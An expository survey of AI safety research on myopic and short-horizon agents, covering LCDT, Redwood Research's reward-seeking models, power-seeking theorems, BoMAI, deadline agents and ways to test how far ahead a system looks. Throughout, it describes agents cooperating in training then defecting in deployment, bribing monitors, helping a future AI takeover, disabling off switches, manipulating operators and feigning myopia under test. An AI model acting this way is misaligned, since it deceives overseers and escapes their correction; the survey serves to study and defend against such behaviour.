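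One of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems shows the intended benefit of myopia. An agent makes one move in training and then one in deployment, but can't tell which it is in and doesn't remember earlier moves. Defecting in training earns a reward of 1, after which the overseer stops the agent. Defecting in deployment earns 4, and cooperating earns nothing by itself. The best policy is to defect with a probability of 5/8, which earns about 1.56 on average, compared with 1 for always defecting. An agent with this policy sometimes cooperates in training and then defects in deployment.

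An LCDT agent always defects. It believes nothing it does in training can affect the overseer's decision, so it is indifferent in training, and in deployment it prefers 4 to 0. Its designers see the bad behaviour in training, where they can correct it, even though always defecting makes the agent look worse. Hubinger says the whole aim is for the agent to misbehave in deployment only if it also misbehaves in training.

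LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent won't ask a person to open a door, because it believes that the request will have no effect. For the same reason, it is indifferent to approval that a human gives after seeing its action, so LCDT can't be combined with approval rewards in the obvious way. Shimi and Hubinger therefore propose to use LCDT agents mainly to simulate others. Their preferred target is HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of that person, who can consult further copies. Matching HCH's answer doesn't require influencing anyone.

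Most of the criticism concerned the cut arrows. Joe Collman imagined an LCDT agent that can burn someone's kite. The kite's owner can move it left, move it right or gesticulate angrily. If the agent thought it 10% likely that it would burn the kite, it must still believe after the fire that the owner has a 90% chance of having all three options. In the agent's model, either the fire does nothing or the owner is flying a kite that no longer exists. The agent can still calculate an answer, but that answer may be a poor guide to action.

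Hubinger accepted the incoherence, arguing that it affects only the agent's choices and not what it learns. Collman replied that such an agent might do great harm to people for a tiny gain, because it can't account for effects that run through their decisions. Similarly, it might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that its later self will act the same regardless. Hubinger answered that it would do this in training, where designers would notice. That answer works for harms that appear in training and that designers can survive, but it is much weaker for harms that become possible only after deployment.

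LCDT also depends on a correct list of agents. If the causal model represents a person as a network of nerve cells and labels none of them an agent, LCDT cuts no links to that person, and the agent may manipulate them freely. A reader raised a different loophole, involving the agent's uncertainty about its own situation. A hostile system could run 1,000 simulated copies of the LCDT agent and reward them for a certain action. The reward rule wouldn't count as an agent, so LCDT wouldn't cut the link to it.

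LCDT is not myopic in the sense of having a low discount factor. An LCDT agent can start a factory and expect its later self to carry on, if that matches its fixed guess about its own behaviour. With γ = 0.99, it also leaves the original button alone, because pressing it would lower the agent's later reward through a path that involves no one's decision. One reader objected to the name because the agent still plans for future effects. Shimi partly agreed and suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" instead.

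### Rewards from the distant future

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies similar questions to models that want reward. It distinguishes a model that wants a high reward for the whole episode from one that wants a high return on its current action alone. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the two behave identically. The second might be safer, since a single action is unlikely to be enough to seize control of anything.

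A myopic agent would be safer only if its separate actions didn't work together. Suppose that early actions help the model gain control of the reward system, and a later action then determines which actions are rewarded. A causal decision-maker has no reason to reward help it has already received, so the model has no reason to help in its early actions. Redwood Research doubts that this is much protection. Once the model controls the rewards, it gives up almost nothing by rewarding the earlier actions, so even a slight inclination to return favours would be enough to make it do so.

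The same kind of reward could come much later, from a future AI system that has taken control and looks up old records to reward models that helped it. Whether a model today would respond depends on its exact goal. If its goal is only the reward that its developers assign at the usual time, the promise of a later reward gives it no reason to help. If its goal is the highest reward that anyone ever assigns to its present action, it may help now for a reward that arrives years later. For example, if helping lowers its ordinary reward by 0.2 and the promised reward is 1, the model helps when it assigns the promised reward a probability above 20%. This can happen even if its discount factor is 0 for all later actions, because the discount factor determines which steps count, not when someone sets the reward for the current step.

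Redwood Research calls this possibility speculative, but thinks such models might in effect behave like schemers. It mentions a related idea from Carlsmith, in which a model suspects that a future AI system is already simulating it to reward it for helping with a takeover. The reward would then be immediate, so even a strictly one-step agent that follows causal decision theory could respond to it. This is another form of the doubt about which moment it is, and the model's response again depends on how likely it thinks the simulation is.

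Developers could weaken the first incentive by deleting records, so that nobody can later reward a particular action. Redwood Research suggests this for models that monitor other models, because a dangerous system might try to bribe the monitor. But it is unsure how the monitor would weigh other promises that don't need the records but would take more resources to keep.

Redwood Research also doubts that a wish for immediate reward would survive long reflection. If a model mostly wants reward now but also has a weak long-term goal, only the long-term goal gives it much reason to shape what it will want later. It's still uncertain which goal would prevail, because changing its motives also has immediate consequences, and the model's short-term wishes give it reason to care about those.

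## What a short horizon rules out and what it leaves

If training does produce an agent that gives little or no weight to later rewards, that agent would reject some of the plans that worry alignment researchers most. It could still do harm in ways that don't require caring about the future.

### Investments that stop paying

A short horizon removes an agent's incentive to give up reward now for more reward later. Gathering money or computing power usually requires this trade, and so does resisting a future shutdown. *The shutdown problem* explains that many goals give an agent a reason to prevent its shutdown, because it can achieve them better while it is running.

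If such an investment costs c now and adds g to the reward at every later step, it is worth making when

$$\frac{\gamma g}{1-\gamma} > c, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \gamma > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

Suppose an agent must give up 1 unit of reward to disable its off switch, and then gains 2 units on each later step by staying on. It disables the switch if γ is above one third. At γ = 0.1, it does so only if the gain per step is more than nine times the reward it gives up.

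The protection therefore depends on how much immediate reward the agent must give up to disable the switch. If it gives up 0.01 and staying on is worth 1 per step, the threshold for γ falls to about 0.01. If it gives up nothing, any positive γ is enough to make disabling the switch worthwhile, as with the two doors that tied for immediate reward, so only γ = 0 removes the incentive in every case. A more capable agent will probably give up less reward to resist, so a discount factor low enough for today's agent may be too high for its successor.

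### The junction

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study how often agents with different goals would keep their options open. They take a reward function and shuffle which state carries which reward. They say an action tends to be optimal if it does better than the alternative in at least as many shuffles as it does worse. Whether an action meets this standard can depend on the discount factor γ.

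An agent has two moves. One leads to a final state A, where it stays forever. The other leads to a junction, from which it goes on to one of two final states, B or C, and stays there. The rewards per step in these four states are a, j (for the junction), b and c, all drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Up to a common factor, the first move is worth a and the second is worth

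$$(1-\gamma)\,j + \gamma \max(b,c).$$

As γ approaches 1, the junction's own reward stops affecting the choice, and the agent goes there if B or C is better than A. Each of the three final states is equally likely to be the best, so the agent chooses the junction with probability 2/3. The probability falls to 1/2 as γ approaches 0, because the agent then compares only j with a.

The values in between depend on the distribution. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability is exactly 1/2 + γ/6. With 99 final states behind the junction instead of two, the effect of γ is larger:

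| Discount factor γ | Chance of choosing the junction, 2 final states | Chance of choosing the junction, 99 final states |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 94% |
| near 1 | 67% | 99% |

The second case is closer to Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example. Moving left gets the player killed at once, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore does better by staying alive under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

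Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward per step an agent can get from there on, across many goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The definition of power subtracts R(s), the reward of the state itself, because the agent is already there. With uniform rewards, a final state has a power of 1/2 and the two-way junction has a power of 2/3, whatever the discount factor. Heavy discounting therefore reduces the agent's interest in the junction's power, but not the power itself. The extra probability of γ/6 is γ times the difference in power.

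The theorem about larger sets of final states applies only to agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. For γ close to 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources. Another of their theorems holds at every γ, but only if one move offers an exact copy of everything the other offers, including the timing. The junction fails this condition because B and C are one step further away than A.

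A move that leads to more power also isn't always the best one for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of goals at γ = 1.

Real agents are rarely optimal, and trained ones may be far from it and can't observe the whole world. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore study decision procedures that range from optimal to random. This leaves the problem that designers don't choose rewards at random, so a well-chosen reward function may be one of the minority that don't favour power.

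If A is a shutdown state, the probability that a very short-sighted agent avoids it falls to 1/2, because A's reward is as likely as the junction's to be the higher one. In practice, a system that is switched off usually gets no reward, while a working one gets some. Even an agent with γ = 0 will then avoid an action that switches it off at the next step, if that step's reward counts towards its choice. But a short horizon removes the agent's reason to give up reward now to prevent a distant shutdown.

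### Harm within a step

If a step is long, an agent that looks only one step ahead may still have time to make elaborate plans. Suppose a step is a month-long project with a reward of 100, and there is a 5% chance that the overseers switch the agent off before it finishes. Disabling the switch then raises the agent's expected reward by up to 5 at every discount factor, including 0.

If the project is instead divided into 720 one-hour steps, each with its own share of the reward and the risk, disabling the switch is worth only about 0.00001 within one hour, roughly half a million times less than over the whole project. A small loss, such as a minute of work, is then enough to make disabling it a bad choice. This assumes that the reward for each hour doesn't depend on finishing the project.

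A short-sighted agent still wants as much reward as it can get now. An agent that prefers one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute has no reason to build a factory, but it still has a reason to use anything it can turn into a paperclip within the step. If a person assigns the reward before the step ends, the agent also has a reason to flatter, mislead or threaten that person.

### Aims copied from far-sighted people

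A myopic agent can act on long-term aims that aren't its own by imitating someone who has them, as Hubinger's system does when it copies its overseer. An agent trained to imitate someone who saves for retirement also saves, although it doesn't care about retirement. It also seeks influence or keeps its options open if the people it imitates do. MONA's approval reward similarly leads an agent to act on its overseer's foresight, but the overseer at least evaluates each action.

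Imitation adds a further risk if the agent misunderstands what it copies. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that sees a person buy paperclips, concludes that people generally acquire paperclips, and starts turning the universe into them. It is still only trying to do what a human would do at each step. The essay attributes the disaster to a lack of competence and says that myopia can at best affect what an agent is trying to do, not how competent it is.

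### Damage after the horizon

Discounting reduces the weight of distant losses as well as distant gains, so even an agent with γ = 0.99 per day pressed the button when the loss came a year later.

An agent that gives no weight to the next century won't plan a catastrophe for it, but it may use a cheap material that poisons the soil for a century. A far-sighted agent with the right values would avoid the material, but one with the wrong values might do something worse on purpose. A short horizon therefore helps most when designers distrust an agent's aims and least when the main danger is careless damage. Overseers can penalize such damage in the immediate reward only if they foresee it.

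### Gambling near a deadline

Besides favouring risky shortcuts, a short horizon can encourage gambling when the agent doesn't bear the full loss from failure. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. The task ends when the budget reaches zero, so an agent with a budget of 10 can lose at most 10.

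Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A reply can leave the user satisfied (+10), neutral (+1), dissatisfied (−20) or very dissatisfied (−100). The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. With a satisfaction level of 10 and one round left, the options compare as follows:

| Reply | Possible results | Average reward | Average reward if losses stop at 10 |
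|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | **7** | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | **9** |

The user would be better off with the moderate answer, but the assistant gives the extremely detailed one. By the same arithmetic, the gamble is the better choice in the last round whenever the budget is below 50.

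With many rounds left, losing the user also means losing all later rewards. An agent with a small budget then prefers safe actions, and one with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest average reward. In one set of calculations, Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the agent stops choosing the risky action at a horizon between 100 and 200 steps. So a short horizon encourages this kind of gambling only when the agent's budget is also small.

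Raising the penalty for the worst result doesn't help. If the penalty for making the user very dissatisfied were 1,000 instead of 100, the assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10. The designer can instead reward a result that the dangerous action never produces. In the last round, raising the reward for a neutral result above 9 makes asking for detail the best choice, because asking never leads to the same results as the extremely detailed answer. If every available action could lead to the disaster, no change in the rewards for results would rule it out.

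The model has a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent, so it doesn't show how often real systems gamble this way. It does show a combination to avoid, where an agent near its deadline has little left to lose and can impose losses on someone else.

### Holtman's short-horizon planner

Some designs impose a short horizon directly instead of relying on training to produce one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. The agent learns a model of its environment, uses the model to build an imaginary world that ends after N steps, and works out the best plan for that world. It takes the first action of this plan in the real world and then plans again.

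Holtman gives three reasons why this might be safer:

- The agent never starts a plan that pays off only after more than N steps, so overseers have an easier job working out what its actions are for.
- A mistake in its reward function about the distant future has no immediate effect on safety.
- If people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit the fact that it doesn't look further ahead.

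As in Camera Dropbox, the first advantage depends on N being shorter than the shortest dangerous plan. The agent also replans at every step, so it can keep abandoning the plan it was following, like the agent that kept waiting for a growing prize. The design also relies on an accurate learned model. If the model is wrong, an action that looks harmless in the imaginary world may do damage in the real one. Holtman notes that model errors and unsafe exploration can cause failures in almost any agent that learns while it acts. He recommends several independent safety mechanisms in any potentially powerful agent, since none of them can reduce the risk to zero.

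### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with physical isolation. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room. A human operator in the room reads its messages, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

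BoMAI maximises only the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then those rewards are fixed. Taking over the world would therefore not increase its reward. Within the episode, it plans as far ahead as it can and doesn't discount later rewards, so it is a one-step agent only if a whole episode counts as one step.

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions so that BoMAI can learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of such episodes falls towards zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Their safety result also holds only in the long run, and it needs several assumptions:

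- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The agent's possible models of the world include the true one. This makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.
- Among accurate models, those in which the agent's actions affect its rewards through the outside world use more memory than the true model.

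The last assumption is needed because BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer stores. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that changes the number after the episode. Cohen and colleagues therefore lower a model's prior probability for every unit of memory it needs during an episode. As this penalty increases, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

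"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" offers some evidence for the memory assumption. Among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it does not come close to testing the assumption itself. The paper also argues informally that, before the guarantee applies, BoMAI would soon learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there.

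The gap also matters for other designs. A diagram may show that an agent can't gain from influencing something, but the agent acts on its own beliefs, which may correspond to a different diagram. MONA's control-incentive theorem has the same limitation.

BoMAI still has an incentive to influence the operator, who is in the room with it. It earns reward for convincing the operator, so its answer only has to seem correct to them. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure correctable by trial and error. If an answer turns out to be wrong, a team of operators can return with a better understanding of the problem and ask BoMAI for the strongest argument against the next proposal.

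"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" takes seriously the possibility that BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. It answers that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. That is a good reply to an open threat, but it doesn't cover advice that turns out to be harmful, since people would build such a system in order to use its answers outside. BoMAI has no reason to hide a danger in its answers for its own later benefit, but it also has no reason to remove dangers that the operator can't detect.

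### An agent with a deadline

David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed an agent whose rewards end at a fixed time. In Russell's example, the agent can fetch the coffee today even if it is switched off tomorrow, so it has no reason to resist tomorrow's shutdown. The deadline arrives whatever the agent does. The agent also has no reason to corrupt its own clock, because it would then keep acting after the deadline, which its current reward function heavily penalizes.

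A large penalty creates a problem if the shutdown might fail. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the penalty is 10,000 and there is a 0.1% chance of failure. The agent would give up as much as 10 units of reward to remove that risk, perhaps by building a second machine to make sure that the first one stops. With a penalty of 100, removing the risk is worth at most 0.1, and the agent is more likely just to fetch the coffee. The design works best if the agent has a reliable way to shut down that uses few resources and doesn't interfere with its task. Critics doubt that any shutdown can be completely certain.

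Unlike Holtman's planner, this agent has a horizon that shrinks as time passes. At the start of a week-long task, it looks a week ahead, so it can still choose any harmful plan that yields reward within that week. Near the end, it may start to gamble if it has little reward left to lose.

Dalrymple's larger proposal, the Open Agency Architecture, also uses time limits. According to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, one model generates a high-level strategy, which people examine with a range of safety techniques. Separate agents then carry out parts of the strategy, each trained for one task and given a time-bound goal. This assumes people can recognise a dangerous strategy and divide a good one into tasks with clear deadlines.

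### Effects that no decision aimed at

A series of short-sighted choices can have a large long-run effect that the agent never aimed at. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and the stock grows by 10% between seasons. A one-step agent that can catch up to 20 tonnes per season takes as much as it can. The stock at the start of each season falls from 100 to 88, 75, 60, 44, 27 and 7 tonnes, and in the seventh season the agent catches the last fish. Its total catch is about 127 tonnes. An agent that caught 9.09 tonnes per season would start every season with 100 tonnes in the lake, and its total catch would be larger from the fifteenth season onwards.

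Power can build up in the same way. Suppose an AI assistant finishes each day's work a little faster if it gets one more permission, and nobody withdraws the old ones. After 200 days, it may have access to most of a company's systems. A far-sighted agent that wanted control might have made the same requests, but here each request was worth making for that day's work alone. An overseer who checks the requests one at a time will therefore find a good reason for each.

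The people who use short-sighted agents usually have longer horizons. Someone who wants their bank balance to keep growing will start a new time-limited agent each day, and can pass on the previous agent's notes, accounts and permissions. If they also keep the versions that made the most money over the past year, they add a second layer of selection like the one that produced cooperation in population-based training. The system as a whole can then pursue a long-term goal, even if the agents don't cooperate across episodes on their own.

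Designers can keep some effects from accumulating by resetting permissions and records between episodes. They can't reset a company's accounts or a lake, so someone still has to monitor the effects that build up there.

### What a short horizon costs

In the junction example with uniform rewards, an agent with γ near 1 ends up in the best of the three final states, where the average reward is 3/4 per step. An agent with γ near 0 averages 2/3, or about 11% less. The loss can be much larger when a good outcome requires an initial sacrifice. The worker who needed a day of unpleasant training to get a licence earns 2 a day instead of 5 by skipping the training. A one-step agent will also never spend a step on research or maintenance to benefit later steps unless someone adds a reward for it.

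MONA-style approval can recover part of the performance lost to a short horizon, but the overseer then has to foresee the long-term effects of the agent's actions, which adds work and carries the risks that Richard Ngo pointed out. Some of the performance is still lost, so developers who compete on results have a reason to lengthen the horizon.

Google DeepMind's main safety plan relies on protections other than a short horizon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out two lines of defence against AI systems that knowingly cause harm. The first uses better oversight and more robust training to give the model the right aims. The second uses monitoring and access control to limit the damage if the first fails. The paper lists "safer design patterns", interpretability and uncertainty estimation as ways to strengthen these defences. Since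 a short horizon leaves many kinds of harm possible, it seems best suited to a supporting role of this kind. The paper also concentrates on measures that developers can easily add to current training methods, and BoMAI clearly does not meet that standard.

A more basic objection is that useful work requires long-range reasoning. An agent that designs a power station has to think about what will happen in 30 years. Some critics of myopia accept that an agent could in principle think about the distant future without caring about it, but doubt that anyone knows how to build one. They think most programs that are good at working out how to bring about distant events would also tend to pursue them.

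The language models that plan their rhymes are a small counterexample, since they learned at least modest foresight from predicting the next token. But planning a line of verse is very different from planning a power station. A system that can plan a power station might acquire long-term goals of the kind discussed in the previous section, even if its training never rewarded them.

Another reply is that people, or a model that only proposes plans, could do the long-range thinking while agents with short horizons do the individual tasks, as in Dalrymple's architecture. *Safe AI should be bounded and multi-agent* makes a related argument for combining agents with limited abilities and resources into a system that is competent as a whole. Limited resources aren't the same as a short horizon, though.

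Dividing the work lets people inspect long-range plans before anyone acts on them, but it also makes that inspection essential. If the power station's design is dangerous and nobody notices, a short horizon in the agent that pours the concrete does little good.

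## How to test how far ahead a learned system looks

A developer who relies on a short horizon for safety needs to check that the system has one. The developer can change a later consequence, keep the immediate payoff the same, and see whether the system's choice changes. Watching its choices in a single setting isn't enough, because many combinations of rewards and discount factor lead to the same choices. The test is straightforward for simple agents but hard to do cleanly with language models.

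### Why choices in one setting don't reveal the discount factor

An evaluator who knows an agent's rewards can bound its discount factor γ from a single choice. If pressing the button earns 1 now and loses 10 at the next step, an agent that leaves the button alone must have a γ of at least 0.1. But nobody knows these rewards for a learned system. Developers know what they rewarded in training, and the system may have learned a different objective.

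Suppose an agent chooses with some randomness and leaves the button alone 90% of the time. In the logit model, which economists often use for such choices, the natural logarithm of the odds equals the difference in value between the options. The odds here are 9 to 1, so leaving the button alone is worth about 2.2 more than pressing it. All of these agents fit:

| Discount factor γ | Immediate reward for pressing | Loss at the next step | Worth of a press |
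|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | any | −2.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 32 | −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.4 | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.6 | −2.2 |

The first agent just dislikes pressing the button, while the others tolerate pressing it but care about the bill. Observing a million more choices would give a more precise estimate of the 90% figure, but it wouldn't rule out any of these agents.

Econometricians have studied this problem for decades because they want to infer people's patience from decisions about work, schooling or retirement. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, consider a person who chooses among several options in two periods. Each option's utility has a part that depends on observable circumstances and a random part. The researcher has to assume a discount factor, a distribution for the random part, and the present and future value of one reference option.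 Exactly one set of current utilities for the other options then fits the data. Assuming a different discount factor gives a different set of utilities that fits equally well.

Magnac and Thesmar also cite a 1993 proof by Charles Manski that any such model of a forward-looking person is indistinguishable from a static model, whose discount factor is 0. The Q* equivalence gives the same result for agents that always choose the best action.

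Computer scientists meet the problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's rewards from its actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that get a small bonus for varying their actions and therefore choose as in the logit model. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in state s, and let λ be the size of the bonus. Now choose any function v that gives each state a number. The observed behaviour is optimal for the reward

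$$f(s,a) = \lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

and v is then the agent's value function. The formula works for every γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

Many sets of rewards fit the same behaviour because there are more unknown rewards than independent probabilities to infer them from. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values of the states. The repeated button has two states and two actions, so even an observer who knows γ has only two numbers from which to work out four rewards.

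At γ = 0, the formula reduces to λ ln π(a|s) plus a number that is the same for every action. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a myopic agent in this way. Such a method will find a one-step utility for any agent, so finding one is not evidence that the agent is myopic.

### Information that narrows the answer

An observer needs more than one setting to separate immediate rewards from the value of later states. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same rewards is enough to recover those rewards up to a constant, if the agents have different discount factors or face environments that respond to their actions in sufficiently different ways. The observer must know both discount factors, so the theorem doesn't give a way to measure an unknown one.

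Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, treat the discount factor as the unknown. They note that economists usually assume a plausible value, such as 0.95. Applied researchers who try to estimate it often look for a variable that changes expected future utility but not current utility. For example, a textbook's resale price doesn't affect how useful the book is this term, but it matters to a student who thinks ahead. The expected quality of future games also affects whether a far-sighted customer buys a console today.

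Abbring and Daljord prove that one such comparison narrows the possible discount factors to a finite set, if one excludes values near 1. The set can contain more than one value, though many researchers had assumed otherwise. Suppose a change lowers the reward for pressing by 5 at the next step and raises it by 5 at the step after. The worth of a press then changes by −5γ + 5γ², which is −0.8 whether the agent has γ = 0.2 or γ = 0.8. A second change that lowers the reward at only one step distinguishes these two agents.

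This approach still depends on assumptions about the random part of people's choices. Abbring and Daljord take its distribution as known, and cite earlier work showing that almost any discount factor can fit if the distribution is nearly unrestricted. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, instead use assumptions from economic theory about the payoffs, such as that a larger amount is never worse, or that each extra unit adds less than the one before. These assumptions give equations and inequalities that can determine the discount factor. They are reasonable for a firm's profits, but no comparable theory describes a neural network's payoffs.

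### Small errors in the assumed discount factor

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can make the rewards inferred from behaviour badly wrong. Their theorem covers all the standard models of how behaviour depends on reward, in any environment where actions affect the next state.

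Potential-based shaping is the cause. Suppose that pressing the button costs an extra 900 now and pays an extra 1,000 at the next step. For an agent with γ = 0.9, these amounts cancel, so they don't affect its behaviour. Someone who assumes γ = 0.91 will calculate a net gain of 10 from them and value pressing at 1 − 9.1 + 10 = 1.9, when its value to the real agent is −8. The observer can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether its rewards include such a pair of payments, but if the assumed γ is slightly wrong, including them can change the predicted choice.

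This is a worst-case result, and few real agents will have rewards of 900 and 1,000 that cancel. But it means an evaluator who has to guess γ can't guarantee that the inferred rewards are roughly right. Skalse and Abate find the result surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell later which value produced a policy.

The discount weights also may not shrink at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (+30). If a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1+t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so the person buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home instead.

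No constant discount factor produces this behaviour with these rewards. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor therefore has to infer different rewards, and might conclude that the person enjoys buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that when agents discount non-exponentially, their behaviour in general doesn't contain enough information about the rewards to identify the optimal policy, even with unlimited data.

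### A patient agent that forecasts badly

An agent can also look impatient because it can't predict later rewards accurately. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models an agent that gives later rewards full weight but has to estimate them by imagining them. The estimates are right on average, but their random error grows with the delay.

A sensible agent doesn't take a noisy estimate at face value. It combines the estimate with what it knows about rewards of that kind in general, and gives the estimate less weight the noisier it is. Suppose that such rewards average 0 with variance σᵤ², and that the error in imagining a reward t steps away has variance σₑ²t. The agent's average forecast of a reward u is then D(t)u, where

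$$D(t) = \frac{1}{1+\alpha t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_u^2}.$$

This is the hyperbolic discount function, although the agent doesn't discount. With α = 0.2, the average forecast of a reward of 100 five steps away is 50. If the average reward of that kind isn't 0, forecasts shrink towards that average instead, so the agent may overrate a poor distant outcome.

For the button, the relevant delay is one step, and D(1) = 1/(1+α). This has the same form as γ = 1/(1+ρ), so the noise ratio α corresponds to the discount rate ρ. If α is above 9, the average forecast of the loss of 10 is below 1, so an agent acting on that forecast presses the button. An agent that doesn't discount the future but forecasts it very badly can therefore look like one with a discount rate above 900%.

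The two agents differ in how they respond to information. According to Gabaix and Laibson, apparent impatience from poor forecasting should shrink with experience or time to think, and disappear if the agent learns exactly what will happen. An agent that forecasts poorly also changes its mind like a hyperbolic discounter, but it doesn't want to restrict its later choices, because it expects to be better informed by then.

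In one experiment, monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen. In a foraging task with the same timing, they showed very little discounting. A language model that neglects later consequences in an unfamiliar task may likewise not understand the task, so an evaluator should first check that the model can predict those consequences.

A new model that forecasts better than its predecessor could look further ahead even if its objective is the same. Evidence that a system ignores the future is therefore less reassuring if the system also predicts the future poorly.

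### Changing only the later consequence

The most direct test keeps the immediate payoff the same and changes only what happens later. With the button, pressing always pays 1 now, and the evaluator varies the loss at the next step. Four kinds of agent should respond as follows:

| Agent | Loss of 0 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 10 | Loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step agent rewarded with the immediate payoff | press | press | press | press |
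| Planner with γ = 0.05 | press | press | press | leave |
| Planner with γ = 0.9 | press | press | leave | leave |
| One-step agent with a fixed approval reward of −8 for pressing | leave | leave | leave | leave |

At a loss of 10, the last two agents make the same choice, but at a loss of 1 only the planner presses. The first two agents differ only when the loss is above 20, so a test with small losses can't distinguish heavy discounting from complete myopia.

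If an agent stops taking an immediate reward of 1 when the resulting loss one step later reaches L, its discount factor is 1/L. Moving the loss to a later step shows how the weights shrink. A planner with γ = 0.9 switches at a loss of 1.11 one step away and 1.23 two steps away. Moving the loss into the next episode or past the end of the task shows whether the agent ignores losses beyond that boundary. This matters more for safety than the exact value of γ, since ordinary reinforcement learning rewards looking ahead within an episode.

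If an agent chooses with some randomness, the evaluator can estimate γ by comparing the effects of two changes. Raising the immediate reward by 1 raises the log-odds of pressing by some amount, and lowering the next step's loss by 1 raises them by γ times that amount. Dividing the second effect by the first therefore gives γ, whatever the unit of reward. For the agent that presses 10% of the time, the first change raises the rate to 23%. The second raises it to 21% if γ is 0.9 but only to 11% if γ is 0.1. Telling 23% from 21% reliably takes more than 4,000 trials of each kind, so larger changes are more practical.

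The agent must know about the change but not retrain on it. A one-step agent that trains in the new setting with an up-to-date approval reward will learn to press when the loss is small, so the evaluator will have tested the training process instead of the agent. This test therefore differs from Krueger and colleagues' unit test, which measures what behavior a learning method produces.

Another difficulty is that an agent trying to predict its overseer's rating may respond to a larger loss because it expects the overseer to disapprove. The evaluator can check for this by telling the agent that the overseer won't learn of the change, since only a planner that cares about the loss itself will then still respond.

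Changing the later consequence tells the evaluator more if the agent's choice changes too than if it stays the same. If the choice changes, and the evaluator has ruled out approval as the explanation, something in the system takes the later consequence into account. If the choice stays the same, the agent may be myopic, but it may also have misunderstood the situation, found the stakes too small or acted on a fixed rule. A far-sighted agent that recognises the test could also make the short-sighted choice on purpose, because appearing myopic might bring it more freedom later.

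### The steering experiment on InstructGPT

In late 2022, two researchers looked for this kind of foresight in OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models. They asked each model to pick one of two statements at random, with equal probability. One statement was harmless and the other was offensive or false. Each had a neutral label, such as "A" or "B", and the researchers measured only the probabilities of the two labels as the next token. They reasoned that if a model avoided the label of the offensive or false statement, it might be anticipating that it would have to write the statement next.

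The test used more than 1,000 prompts, made by combining about 32 pairs of statements with about 25 templates. Three of the four InstructGPT models noticeably avoided the offensive option. When both statements were of the same kind, these models chose each about half the time. The researchers warned that their error bars were probably too narrow because the prompts repeated so much material.

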